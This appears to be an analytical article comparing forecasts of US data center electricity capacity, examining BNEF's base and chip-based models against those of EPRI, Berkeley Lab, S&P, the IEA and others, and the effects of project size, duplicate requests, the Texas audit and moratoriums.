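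### Why is current capacity hard to measure?

BNEF's figure of about 41 GW for the end of 2025, which turned out to be 16% too low, involved little forecasting. It was almost the same as the 40 GW that TechCrunch gave on December 1, 2025, as BNEF's estimate of current demand. The later count was 47 GW. It is much more likely that most of the extra 6 or 7 GW was already running and BNEF hadn't counted it yet than that developers opened it all in December, which would have been more than half of the whole year's growth.

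Utility Dive reports that almost every region had more capacity than BNEF expected, and that the largest miss was in Texas, which had 8.9 GW instead of the expected 7.4 GW. The Texas miss accounts for only about a quarter of the national error.

But it makes BNEF's longer-term forecast for Texas look badly out of date. In December, Axios (2025) reported that BNEF expected the state's capacity to "more than double" to 14 GW by 2035, so BNEF must have thought Texas had less than 7 GW at the time. According to the later count, developers had already built nearly two-thirds of the 14 GW by the end of that month.

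Converted crypto mines may be one reason forecasting has become harder. BloombergNEF noted in its December summary that Texas developers were turning former mining sites into AI data centers. A mine already has land, buildings and a grid connection, so the developer can skip much of the preconstruction stage. Analysts who watch for new construction could easily miss a conversion until the new servers are running.

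Other organizations' counts differ even more. Utility Dive reported that Bloom Energy, which makes on-site power equipment, put operating US data centers at about 25 GW in 2024. BNEF's figure for that year was almost 35 GW.

Estimates for individual states differ in a similar way. S&P Global (2026) cites a forecast by 451 Research, its technology research business, that Virginia's data centers will need 16.6 GW of utility power in 2026, up 27.7% in a year. The forecast implies that Virginia needed 13 GW in 2025 and Ohio up to 3.5 GW. Together, the two states would have had about as much data center demand as BNEF counts in all 13 states of PJM.

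Some of these differences come from definitions, since S&P's totals include crypto mines. Companies also rarely disclose how much of each campus is running, so researchers have to estimate it.

### Why do bigger projects make forecasts less certain?

At the July briefing, BNEF's Nathalie Limandibhratha said that a year earlier her team would have considered a 1 GW project large. The pipeline now has more than 70 projects of roughly 1 GW or more, which she said were "really skewing the project pipeline" and pushing the forecast up.

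Large projects make a forecast less certain even when they don't change the expected total. Suppose developers plan 10 GW of data centers, and each project has a 50% chance of success. On average they will build 5 GW, however many projects there are. The standard deviation measures how far the result typically falls from that average. For equal-sized, independent projects:

*standard deviation = planned capacity × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

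Here *p* is each project's chance of success and *n* is the number of projects. The table also covers the case where projects tend to succeed or fail together, with a fairly weak correlation of 0.2.

| How developers divide 10 GW | Expected capacity | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if correlated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 projects of 100 MW | 5 GW | 0.5 GW | 2.3 GW |
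| 10 projects of 1 GW | 5 GW | 1.6 GW | 2.6 GW |
| 1 project of 10 GW | 5 GW | 5.0 GW | 5.0 GW |

With 100 small, independent projects, the result will nearly always be between 4 and 6 GW. If the 10 GW is instead a single campus, the result will be either 0 or 10 GW, so a forecast of 5 GW will be off by 5 GW.

Real projects aren't independent, because a transformer shortage, a fall in demand for AI or a statewide pause on permits could delay dozens of them at once. Even the weak correlation in the table removes most of the advantage of having many small projects.

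For BNEF's national forecast, these shared risks probably matter more than project size. If the pipeline contained 70 independent 1 GW projects, each with a 50% chance of being built, the standard deviation of the total capacity built would be about 4 GW, which is tiny compared with BNEF's 88 GW revision. If the projects' outcomes had a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation would be about 16 GW.

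Campus size matters much more to a local utility or regional grid operator. A single 10 GW campus would draw more power than all the data centers in ERCOT at the end of 2025, so a regional forecast can depend on one company's decision.

The calculation exaggerates one part of the problem by treating each project as all or nothing. Developers usually open large campuses in phases and can stop early if they lose a customer or can't get enough power. A 10 GW plan might therefore produce 3 GW rather than zero or 10 GW. But the forecaster then has to estimate how much of each campus the developer will finish.

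### What if developers get faster?

Developers' efficiency mostly affects when capacity opens. The base forecast adds about 15 GW a year, so if every project opened a year earlier or later than BNEF expects, the total for any given year would rise or fall by about 15 GW. For 2030, that is a change of about 13%, even if no projects are cancelled.

Developers could save a year by using standard building designs, ordering electrical equipment before they have a site, or assembling more of a data center in a factory. But these steps won't help much if the finished building has to wait for power.

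BNEF can't estimate construction speed and power supply separately, because a developer that builds faster needs its grid connection sooner, and one that expects a late connection has little reason to hurry.

### Developers that have never built a data center

For the July report, BloombergNEF examined the 150 largest announced US projects. Of the largest 100, 52 belong to companies that have never built a data center. Those 52 projects would average 1.7 GW each and total 87 GW, nearly twice the combined capacity of all US data centers at the end of 2025.

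A new developer needs financing, land, power and a customer, and often can't get one without the others. For example, lenders want a signed tenant, while tenants want to know the site will have power. Latitude Media describes the expertise required as "difficult to fake".

BNEF expects more trouble carrying out the plans, though it doesn't predict that inexperience will cause cancellations. In the past, developers' risks have fallen once construction starts, but BNEF thinks they may now be rising in some places, including West Texas.

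Experienced developers are also attempting much larger projects than before. BNEF measures this with a "developer scaling factor", which is a project's size divided by the size of the largest project its developer has delivered. For the 100 largest projects, the median factor rose from 2.1 in the first quarter of 2015 to 8.7 in the last quarter of 2025.

BNEF probably left newcomers out of that median. A company with no finished projects has no scaling factor, because calculating one means dividing by zero. If BNEF had treated the factor as infinite for 52 of the 100 projects, the median would have been infinite too. So the 8.7 probably covers only developers with finished projects and understates the leap for the typical project on the list.

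However, the scaling factor excludes work in progress. A company that has built most of a 1 GW campus has learned a lot, but its largest delivered project might still be 100 MW. The median would rise during any boom in which projects grew faster than developers could finish them, even if all the developers were competent.

If newcomers built 10 percentage points more or less of their 87 GW, the total built would change by 8.7 GW. If BNEF assumed that newcomers would finish 70% by 2035 and they finished only 40%, its forecast would be 26 GW too high.

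If a newcomer fails, a hyperscaler might still buy the site and finish the project. Many newcomers may even be planning to sell.

### How do duplicate projects inflate the pipeline?

The pipeline can grow even when demand for data centers doesn't, most simply when a developer shops one project around to several places.

Competition for tenants has a similar effect and is harder to detect. Suppose an AI company wants 1 GW, and four developers each propose a 1 GW campus, hoping to sign the company as a tenant. All four sites are real, so a careful tracker would list 4 GW, but the company needs only 1 GW.

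Past build rates correct for duplicate projects only if the level of duplication stays the same. If two developers used to compete for each tenant and now four do, the build rate has fallen from 50% to 25%. A forecaster who kept using 50% would predict twice as much capacity as developers will build.

In Texas, for example, developers and other customers had requested 474 GW of new power by August 2026, and data centers accounted for about 90% of it, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. That is about 427 GW for data centers, more than twice what BNEF expects for the entire country in 2035. It is also more than the 325 GW that BNEF's chip-based model gives for AI servers worldwide, so even all of those servers together couldn't fill the data centers requested in Texas.

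Governor Greg Abbott's audit, which paused new connections from August 3, could remove some of the weaker requests. Regulators and ERCOT will deny connections to projects that don't comply, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Texas already had some rules of this kind under a June 2025 law, which created disclosure requirements for customers that need 75 MW or more, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

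Estimates of the audit's scope vary widely. Grid officials said it would cover 250 to 300 projects with about 200 GW of future demand, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) notes that the order leaves out many other projects. By mid-September, ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers, according to Weber's *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026).

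BNEF's estimate was only a quarter of the capacity the officials gave. It warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centers and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). BNEF may have looked at a different group of projects, but a firm that tracks individual sites would also probably leave out many of the requests in a grid operator's queue.

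ERCOT said it would complete the audit by December, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. The results could give forecasters a much better idea of how many requests are serious. In the meantime, the pause makes ERCOT's own work harder. Walton (2026) reports in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* that officials said the pause could affect ERCOT's next long-term demand forecast.

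### How much could moratoriums change the forecast?

A week before BNEF published its July forecast, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centers. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's environmental agency to stop reviewing incomplete permit applications for data centers that can draw at least 50 MW. Regulators will use the pause to study how data centers affect electricity, water, air quality and noise.

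According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), the order doesn't cover local permits, applications that were complete by July 14, or data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

New York is too small a market for its one-year pause on state permits to change the national forecast much. As of May, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of data centers there (Linklaters, 2026). Even if BNEF's forecast included all 12 GW and developers built none of it, the 2035 total would fall by only 6%.

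State lawmakers want stricter rules. In June, before Hochul's order, they passed a bill with its own one-year moratorium and new obligations for developers. The Senate approved it 44 to 16 and the Assembly 102 to 39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that the bill had not yet reached Hochul on December 2.

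Other states have been more hesitant. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on data centers above 20 MW, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026). Latitude Media reported in July that 15 legislatures had considered temporary bans and that nearly half of the proposals had already failed.

Cities and counties have moved faster. S&P Global reports that the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, had counted 54 local moratoriums by late July. By early August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

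Most of these places have few data centers, but Loudoun County, at the center of northern Virginia's data center cluster, is one exception. Its board voted in September to pause new applications, DCD reports.

Some opponents want a ban rather than a pause. Voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers from the city with 88% support, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. The ban stays in force unless voters reverse it. Opposition can also shrink a project. In Utah, the investor Kevin O'Leary said his AI data center would be smaller after lawmakers demanded cuts, Fox Business reports.

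The politics could still shift in developers' favor. Opposition to data centers transformed the 2026 midterm campaigns but also prompted President Donald Trump to defend the industry, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (Levy, 2026).

Short pauses would have little effect on BNEF's totals. Texas has about 20% of the US pipeline. If it also accounts for 20% of the 15 GW that BNEF expects developers to add each year, delaying every project there by a year would lower the national total by about 3 GW, and a four-month audit would lower it by about 1 GW. The effect would be much larger if pauses became permanent or if many big markets adopted them together.

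BNEF can't estimate how likely that is from past build rates, because they come from years when no state had a moratorium. BNEF published its forecast two weeks before Abbott's order, so the forecast couldn't have included the Texas pause.

Moratoriums could make the pipeline grow while construction slows. A developer that loses a site in one county may propose the same project in another, and a developer that fears losing a site may apply in several places. A forecaster who multiplied the larger pipeline by an old build rate would then raise the forecast when it should fall.

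## How do the two models compare with other forecasts?

Other forecasters have to judge the same growing pipeline, and their lowest and highest estimates for 2030 are "over 100GW" apart, according to BNEF's client report, which Axios quotes. BNEF's analysts called their base forecast relatively conservative and placed it in the middle of other firms' estimates, Utility Dive reported. In December, Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025) described BNEF's forecast at the time as conservative next to those of Goldman Sachs, BCG and McKinsey.

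The claim is hard to check because forecasters measure different things. S&P Global forecasts grid power, including power for crypto mines. *Powering Intelligence*, by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for the power industry, gives IT capacity and annual energy use. The *National Load Growth Report 2025*, by the consulting firm Grid Strategies, adds up utilities' forecasts. Together, these forecasts project that peak demand will grow by 166 GW in five years, with data centers causing about 55% of the growth.

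The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization, forecasts in *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* that US electricity consumption will rise by more than 420 TWh over five years. It attributes around half of the increase to data centers in *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*. In its *2026 Global Data Center Outlook*, the real estate firm JLL expects up to 200 GW of data center capacity worldwide in 2030. The US would have about 90 GW of that if it kept its current share.

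The table converts these figures to installed capacity where possible, assuming 60% utilization for energy forecasts and a PUE of 1.3 for EPRI's IT capacity. Where a source gives only growth, the table adds it to BNEF's 47 GW for 2025 or, for the IEA, to about 234 TWh. The results could easily be off by 10 or 20 GW.

| Forecast | Date | Built from | Published for 2030 | Rough capacity in 2030 | Published for 2035 |
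| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEA | 2026 | Server shipments | About 210 TWh of growth in five years | 85 GW | – |
| JLL | 2026 | Market research | About 90 GW (from world total) | 90 GW | – |
| BNEF, base forecast | July 2026 | Tracked projects | 118 GW, 12% of electricity | 118 GW | 194 GW, 20% of electricity |
| Blanford and colleagues (EPRI) | February 2026 | Tracked projects | 56–132 GW of IT capacity, 380–790 TWh | 73–172 GW | – |
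| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | June 2026 | Server and chip shipments | 649 TWh (range 521–843) | 123 GW | – |
| Grid Strategies | November 2025 | Utilities' forecasts | About 91 GW of growth in peak load | 138 GW | – |
| BNEF, chip-based model | July 2026 | AI chip sales | 42 GW above base forecast | 160 GW | 207 GW by 2033 |
| Bank of America | Mid-2026 | Not public | 125 GW of growth in five years | 172 GW | – |
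| S&P Global | April 2026 | Market research | 183 GW of grid power | 183 GW | – |
| Rhodium Group | April 2026 | Assumed growth rates | 10–14% of generation | – | 12–18% of generation |

BNEF's description of the range is accurate. The central estimates run from about 85 to 183 GW, a spread of 98 GW, and including EPRI's low scenario widens the spread to 110 GW. "Relatively conservative" is a fair description of the base forecast, which is in the lower half of the range, 16 GW below the midpoint. Two of the most detailed studies are very close to the base forecast, with EPRI's medium scenario converting to roughly 120 GW and Berkeley Lab's to 123 GW.

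Bank of America and S&P both forecast more capacity in 2030 than the chip-based model, which makes the model look less like an upper bound. But the model's total of about 137 GW in 2030 covers only AI servers and leaves out ordinary computing. Adding the half of the base forecast that isn't for AI would bring the total to 196 GW, above every other forecast in the table.

The forecasts appear to agree even more closely when compared by data centers' share of US electricity, which avoids converting energy to gigawatts. The 2030 share is 12% in BNEF's forecast, 11.8% in Berkeley Lab's and 13% in EPRI's medium scenario. Some of this agreement is accidental, because the forecasters divide by different national totals. Berkeley Lab uses a total of about 5,500 TWh from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability. In that total, consumption outside data centers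 grows by 24% from 2024 to 2030. The IEA's growth forecast implies a total of only about 4,620 TWh, and Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh for data centers would be 14% of that.

Far fewer forecasts are available for 2035, but BNEF's looks high, even though it may be mid-range for 2030. EPRI and Berkeley Lab both stop at 2030, and EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) explains that growth after that probably depends on projects that developers haven't announced yet. BNEF's base forecast for 2035 is 20% of US consumption, or about 19% of generation. That is slightly above the 18% of generation in Rhodium's high scenario, which assumes that demand grows 25% faster through 2035 than in Rhodium's earlier, middle-of-the-road outlook.

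### Why is S&P's forecast so high?

S&P's forecast for 2030 is 65 GW above BNEF's, mostly because S&P starts from a higher figure for 2025: 64.4 GW, compared with a little over 47 GW for BNEF. S&P expects demand to multiply by 2.8 in five years, and BNEF expects capacity to multiply by 2.5. If BNEF's 47 GW grew as fast as S&P expects, it would reach 134 GW. Faster growth therefore explains about 16 GW of the gap, and the higher starting point explains the other 49 GW.

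S&P includes crypto mines but leaves out data centers that ordinary companies run for themselves, so its definition isn't simply broader. It also counts only grid power, so campuses that generate their own power from gas would add to its total. To reach 183 GW, utilities would have to connect about 24 GW a year, more than twice the 10 GW that BNEF considers the record.

S&P's forecast for 2030 has also risen quickly. Its research group expected 117.1 GW in June 2025, and by September S&P Global was reporting 134.4 GW. The April 2026 figure is 56% higher than the June 2025 figure. BNEF's 52% increase in July 2026 was therefore not unusual.

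S&P's energy figures make the latest forecast look more extreme. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* forecasts that consumption will rise from 366 TWh in 2025 to 728 TWh in 2030. Those figures seem to match the September capacity forecast, which would make utilization 62% in 2030. At that rate, the 183 GW in the latest forecast would use about 990 TWh, more than the 950 TWh that IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects for all the world's data centers that year.

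### Does a bigger pipeline justify a bigger forecast?

EPRI uses roughly the same method as BNEF does for its base forecast, but EPRI publishes its build rates. Each EPRI scenario assumes that a different share of the projects at each stage will be operating by 2030.

| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
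| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

The choice of rates can change a forecast by a factor of about three, even for the same list of projects. In an invented example, a pipeline has 20 GW under construction, 40 GW in advanced planning and 100 GW in early planning. If "most" means 90%, the low scenario would add 28 GW, the medium 60 GW and the high 90 GW.

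EPRI counts a much smaller share of early-stage projects than BNEF does. Even its high scenario includes only 30% of them, while BNEF's published totals suggest that roughly 75% of the mostly early-stage capacity that recently entered its pipeline will be built. However, EPRI's figure covers projects that open by 2030 and BNEF's covers those that open by 2035, so a project that takes eight years would count only toward BNEF's. EPRI also warns that the peak demand of new sites is usually well below the capacity their developers announced.

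The IEA is even more skeptical. IEA (2026) notes that requests from large customers to connect in ERCOT grew from about 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, in a region whose record peak demand is 85 GW. It concludes that pipelines alone aren't a reliable guide to future demand. BNEF looked at similar evidence and raised its US forecast for 2030 by half, while the IEA kept its world forecast for 2030 close to the one it published in 2025. The IEA thinks shortages of equipment and grid connections balance the strong investment.

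Opposite views about gas don't seem to explain the difference. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the US, and the base forecast would need about 21 GW. But the IEA also expects developers to need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than their demand to keep a site running reliably. At 70%, 21 GW of data centers would need 36 GW of plants.

Connection requests tend to overstate demand, so the utilities' forecasts that Grid Strategies collected are probably too high. In three years, the utilities' forecast of five-year growth in peak demand rose from 24 GW to 166 GW.

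### How does Berkeley Lab forecast demand from servers?

Berkeley Lab counts machines instead of projects. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) explain in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that this avoids counting projects that haven't yet chosen a power provider. Shipment forecasts are fairly reliable in the near term because customers have already signed contracts, but they get worse further out. The market analysts who supply the lab's data say that orders let them see only six months to two years ahead.

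The June 2026 update from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory starts with shipments of AI chips, which rise from just over 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030. The lab divides the chips among servers of different sizes, for a total of 1.5 million AI servers with such chips in 2024 and 4.4 million in 2030. It then removes old servers:

*servers running this year = servers running last year + new shipments − shipments from five years ago*

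Next, the lab estimates the average power of each type of server:

*average power = power when busy × share of time busy + power when idle × share of time idle*

It assumes that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, based on measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory. It also assumes that servers training AI models are busy 80% of the time, and that by 2030 servers running finished models for users will be busy only 20% of the time, because operators need enough of them to meet peak demand.

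The lab expects training to account for roughly 20% of AI servers' power in 2030, so the average server would be busy 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32% of the time. If a server rated at 10 kilowatts draws its full rating when busy and 2 kilowatts otherwise, its average power is 10 × 0.32 + 2 × 0.68 ≈ 4.6 kilowatts.

The last step adds storage and networking equipment, converts power to annual energy, and multiplies the result by PUE. The lab uses a PUE of about 1.14 for AI sites and 1.36 for the national average in 2030. AI servers account for 55% of the 649 TWh total.

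The lab also tested what happens when one assumption changes at a time.

| Change | Electricity use in 2030 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 649 TWh |
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 TWh |
| 15% more custom AI chips | 664 TWh |
| AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 TWh |
| Servers running finished models are busier, and AI servers draw more when idle | 782 TWh |

How operators run their servers matters more than the other changes, and is also one of the least certain inputs. Several industry experts told the lab that servers running trained models are busy much less than it assumed in 2024, but the lab found no measurements to confirm this. Some experts also thought idle servers might draw as much as 50% of their rated power, because operators keep them ready to respond quickly.

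Berkeley Lab assumes that data centers use 50% of the grid capacity they request, so its 649 TWh corresponds to 148 GW of grid connections. The 782 TWh scenario also corresponds to 148 GW, because changing how busy the servers are doesn't change the capacity they need. At the 60% utilization behind BNEF's figures, 649 TWh would correspond to only 123 GW. But grid connections include a safety margin, so they aren't quite the same as BNEF's installed capacity.

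### Where does Berkeley Lab differ from BNEF's chip-based model?

Berkeley Lab expects data centers to use less energy than BNEF's chip-based model implies, even though neither model, unlike BNEF's base forecast, limits growth to what the grid can supply. At 68% utilization, the chip-based model's 160 GW in 2030 would use about 950 TWh, nearly 50% more than the lab expects, even without counting ordinary data centers.

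Much of the disagreement is about how much of their rated power the servers use. The lab forecasts that AI servers will use about 357 TWh in 2030, an average of 41 GW. If they average 46% of their rating, as in the example above, their combined rating is 89 GW, or about 102 GW with cooling and other overhead. If a busy server draws only 80% of its rating, that total rises to 118 GW. BNEF's chip-based model has about 137 GW of AI servers by then, which is 16% to 34% more. That is a modest difference for two forecasts with separate sales data.

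BNEF and Berkeley Lab also treat the US share of AI chips differently. BNEF allocates 64% of the world's AI chips (measured by power) to the US. Berkeley Lab's data supplier assumes that every custom AI chip goes there, although the lab notes that Google rents out its own chips in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan. The lab's scenario with 15% fewer chips partly corrects for this.

That assumption may help explain why the IEA's US forecast is so much lower, even though both forecasts start from server shipments. The IEA expects chip shipments to grow 2.2 times from 2025 to 2030, and the lab's figure is probably about 2.3 times. But the lab's AI servers would use about 405 TWh in the US alone, including overhead, while the IEA expects AI-focused data centers to use about 465 TWh worldwide. A 64% US share of the IEA's figure would be just under 300 TWh. The categories differ somewhat because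 some AI servers are in ordinary data centers, but the two organizations seem to disagree more about the number and location of the chips than about how fast shipments will grow.

Berkeley Lab's experience also shows that counting chips can mislead. Since the lab's 2024 report, analysts have cut their forecasts of 2030 chip shipments by as much as half, while raising their forecasts of revenue. Manufacturers are selling fewer, larger and more expensive chips than analysts had expected. The lab's suppliers now count future high-end chips in units of one current Nvidia model, so a chip with twice as much silicon as that model counts as two.

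### Why did London Economics think there were too few chips?

The July 2025 finding that US forecasts would take 90% of the world's chip supply comes from London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), which worked backward from the forecasts to the number of chips they would require:

- It added up data center forecasts from grid operators and utilities covering 77% of the US market. Demand in these areas would grow by 57 GW from 2025 through 2030.
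- It estimated that each AI chip, with its share of other equipment and cooling, would need a little over 1,500 watts in 2025 and more than 1,750 watts by 2030.
- Dividing the growth by the power per chip gave 5.8 million new chips a year, or about 35 million over six years.
- It estimated world supply at 3.85 million chips in 2023, rising to 7.9 million in 2030. Manufacturers would make about 39 million chips in the six years, enough for 63 GW.

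The US would therefore need 57 of the 63 GW, or 90%, although it accounted for slightly less than half of world chip demand. A 50% share would give it enough chips for only about 32 GW, little more than half of what the forecasts required.

London Economics International's *LEI finds headline US data center energy demand could not be supported* (2025) made several choices that favored the forecasts it was testing. It used the lowest forecast whenever a grid operator published more than one, left out nearly a quarter of the market, and made assumptions about chip manufacturing that it described as optimistic. If the missing areas grew at the same rate as the rest, US demand would rise by 74 GW and require more chips than the world would produce.

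The weak point in London Economics' forecast turned out to be its assumed growth in chip supply, which averaged 10.7% a year. It took that rate mostly from forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry, which also makes chips for phones, cars and appliances. AI chip sales were growing much faster. Omdia estimated that they rose from $123 billion in 2024 to $207 billion in 2025, or 68%, while London Economics assumed 11% more chips that year. Some of the increase in sales came from higher prices, but probably not most of it.

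The starting count was also too low. It covered only Nvidia, AMD and Intel, so it missed custom chips, which made up 27% of the 7 million AI chips in Berkeley Lab's data for 2024. London Economics' growth rates imply a world total of only 4.6 million that year.

Repeating the calculation with Berkeley Lab's shipments gives a very different result. If shipments grow steadily between the lab's figures for 2024 and 2030, about 78 million chips would go to the US over the six years. The forecasts that London Economics tested would need 35 million of them, or 45 million if the rest of the country is included. Even after a 15% cut for custom chips installed abroad and other errors, the supply would be well above either number.

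### What changed by July 2026?

A year later, BNEF's chip-based model projected that the US would receive more AI chips than its data centers could house and power. To compare the two estimates over the same period, the table adds London Economics' chip figures for 2023 and 2024 and assumes that BNEF's 64% share already applies in 2030.

| AI chip supply, 2023–2030 | London Economics (July 2025) | BNEF chip-based model (July 2026) |
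| --- | --- | --- |
| World | 76 GW | 214 GW |
| US share | 50% | 64% |
| Available to the US | 38 GW | 137 GW |

BNEF's model gives the US 3.6 times as much, because its world supply is 2.8 times as large and its US share is 1.3 times as large.

The increase in world supply could come from more chips or from more power per chip. If BNEF's average chip needed as much power as an Nvidia B200, about 2.56 kilowatts including supporting equipment, BNEF's forecast would have 1.8 times as many chips as London Economics's, each needing 1.6 times as much power. But many AI chips need less power than a B200. Berkeley Lab's figures work out to roughly 1.5 to 1.7 kilowatts per chip in 2030, almost exactly what London Economics assumed, so London Economics's main mistake was probably the number of chips.

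London Economics' estimate of the US share was reasonable at the time, but the share was already rising. In the Nvidia annual reports it cited, US customers provided 31% of revenue in fiscal 2023 and 47% in fiscal 2025. It also cited IEA figures showing that the US had 42 of the world's 97 GW of data center capacity in 2024, but those figures include older buildings and are a weak guide to where new AI chips are going.

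The two studies also made different assumptions about power. London Economics tested a single limit, so its chip calculation didn't depend on whether utilities could serve 57 GW of new demand. BNEF's surplus exists only if customers keep buying chips that they struggle to power.

London Economics' broader case doesn't depend on chips. It also pointed to duplicate requests, weak financial commitments and utilities' incentive to build. If the demand doesn't appear, other customers may have to pay for the unused power plants and lines. Yet even BNEF's base forecast has US capacity growing by about 83 GW from 2024 to 2030, more than the 74 GW that would have been impossible under London Economics' method.

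Chip supply could still hold back growth in the near term. The IEA says bottlenecks in advanced chip manufacturing have tightened, and a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need will probably last until at least the end of 2027. BNEF's surplus builds over a decade, so it is compatible with a shortage in the next year or two.

The IEA also expects a smaller supply of AI chips in the long run. It expects manufacturers to add around 20 GW of AI servers a year worldwide by 2030, or 26 GW with overhead at a PUE of 1.3. With a 64% share, the US would get about 17 GW a year. That would be enough for BNEF's base forecast, which requires about 15 GW a year for data centers of every kind, but not for its chip-based model, which requires 23 GW a year for AI servers alone.
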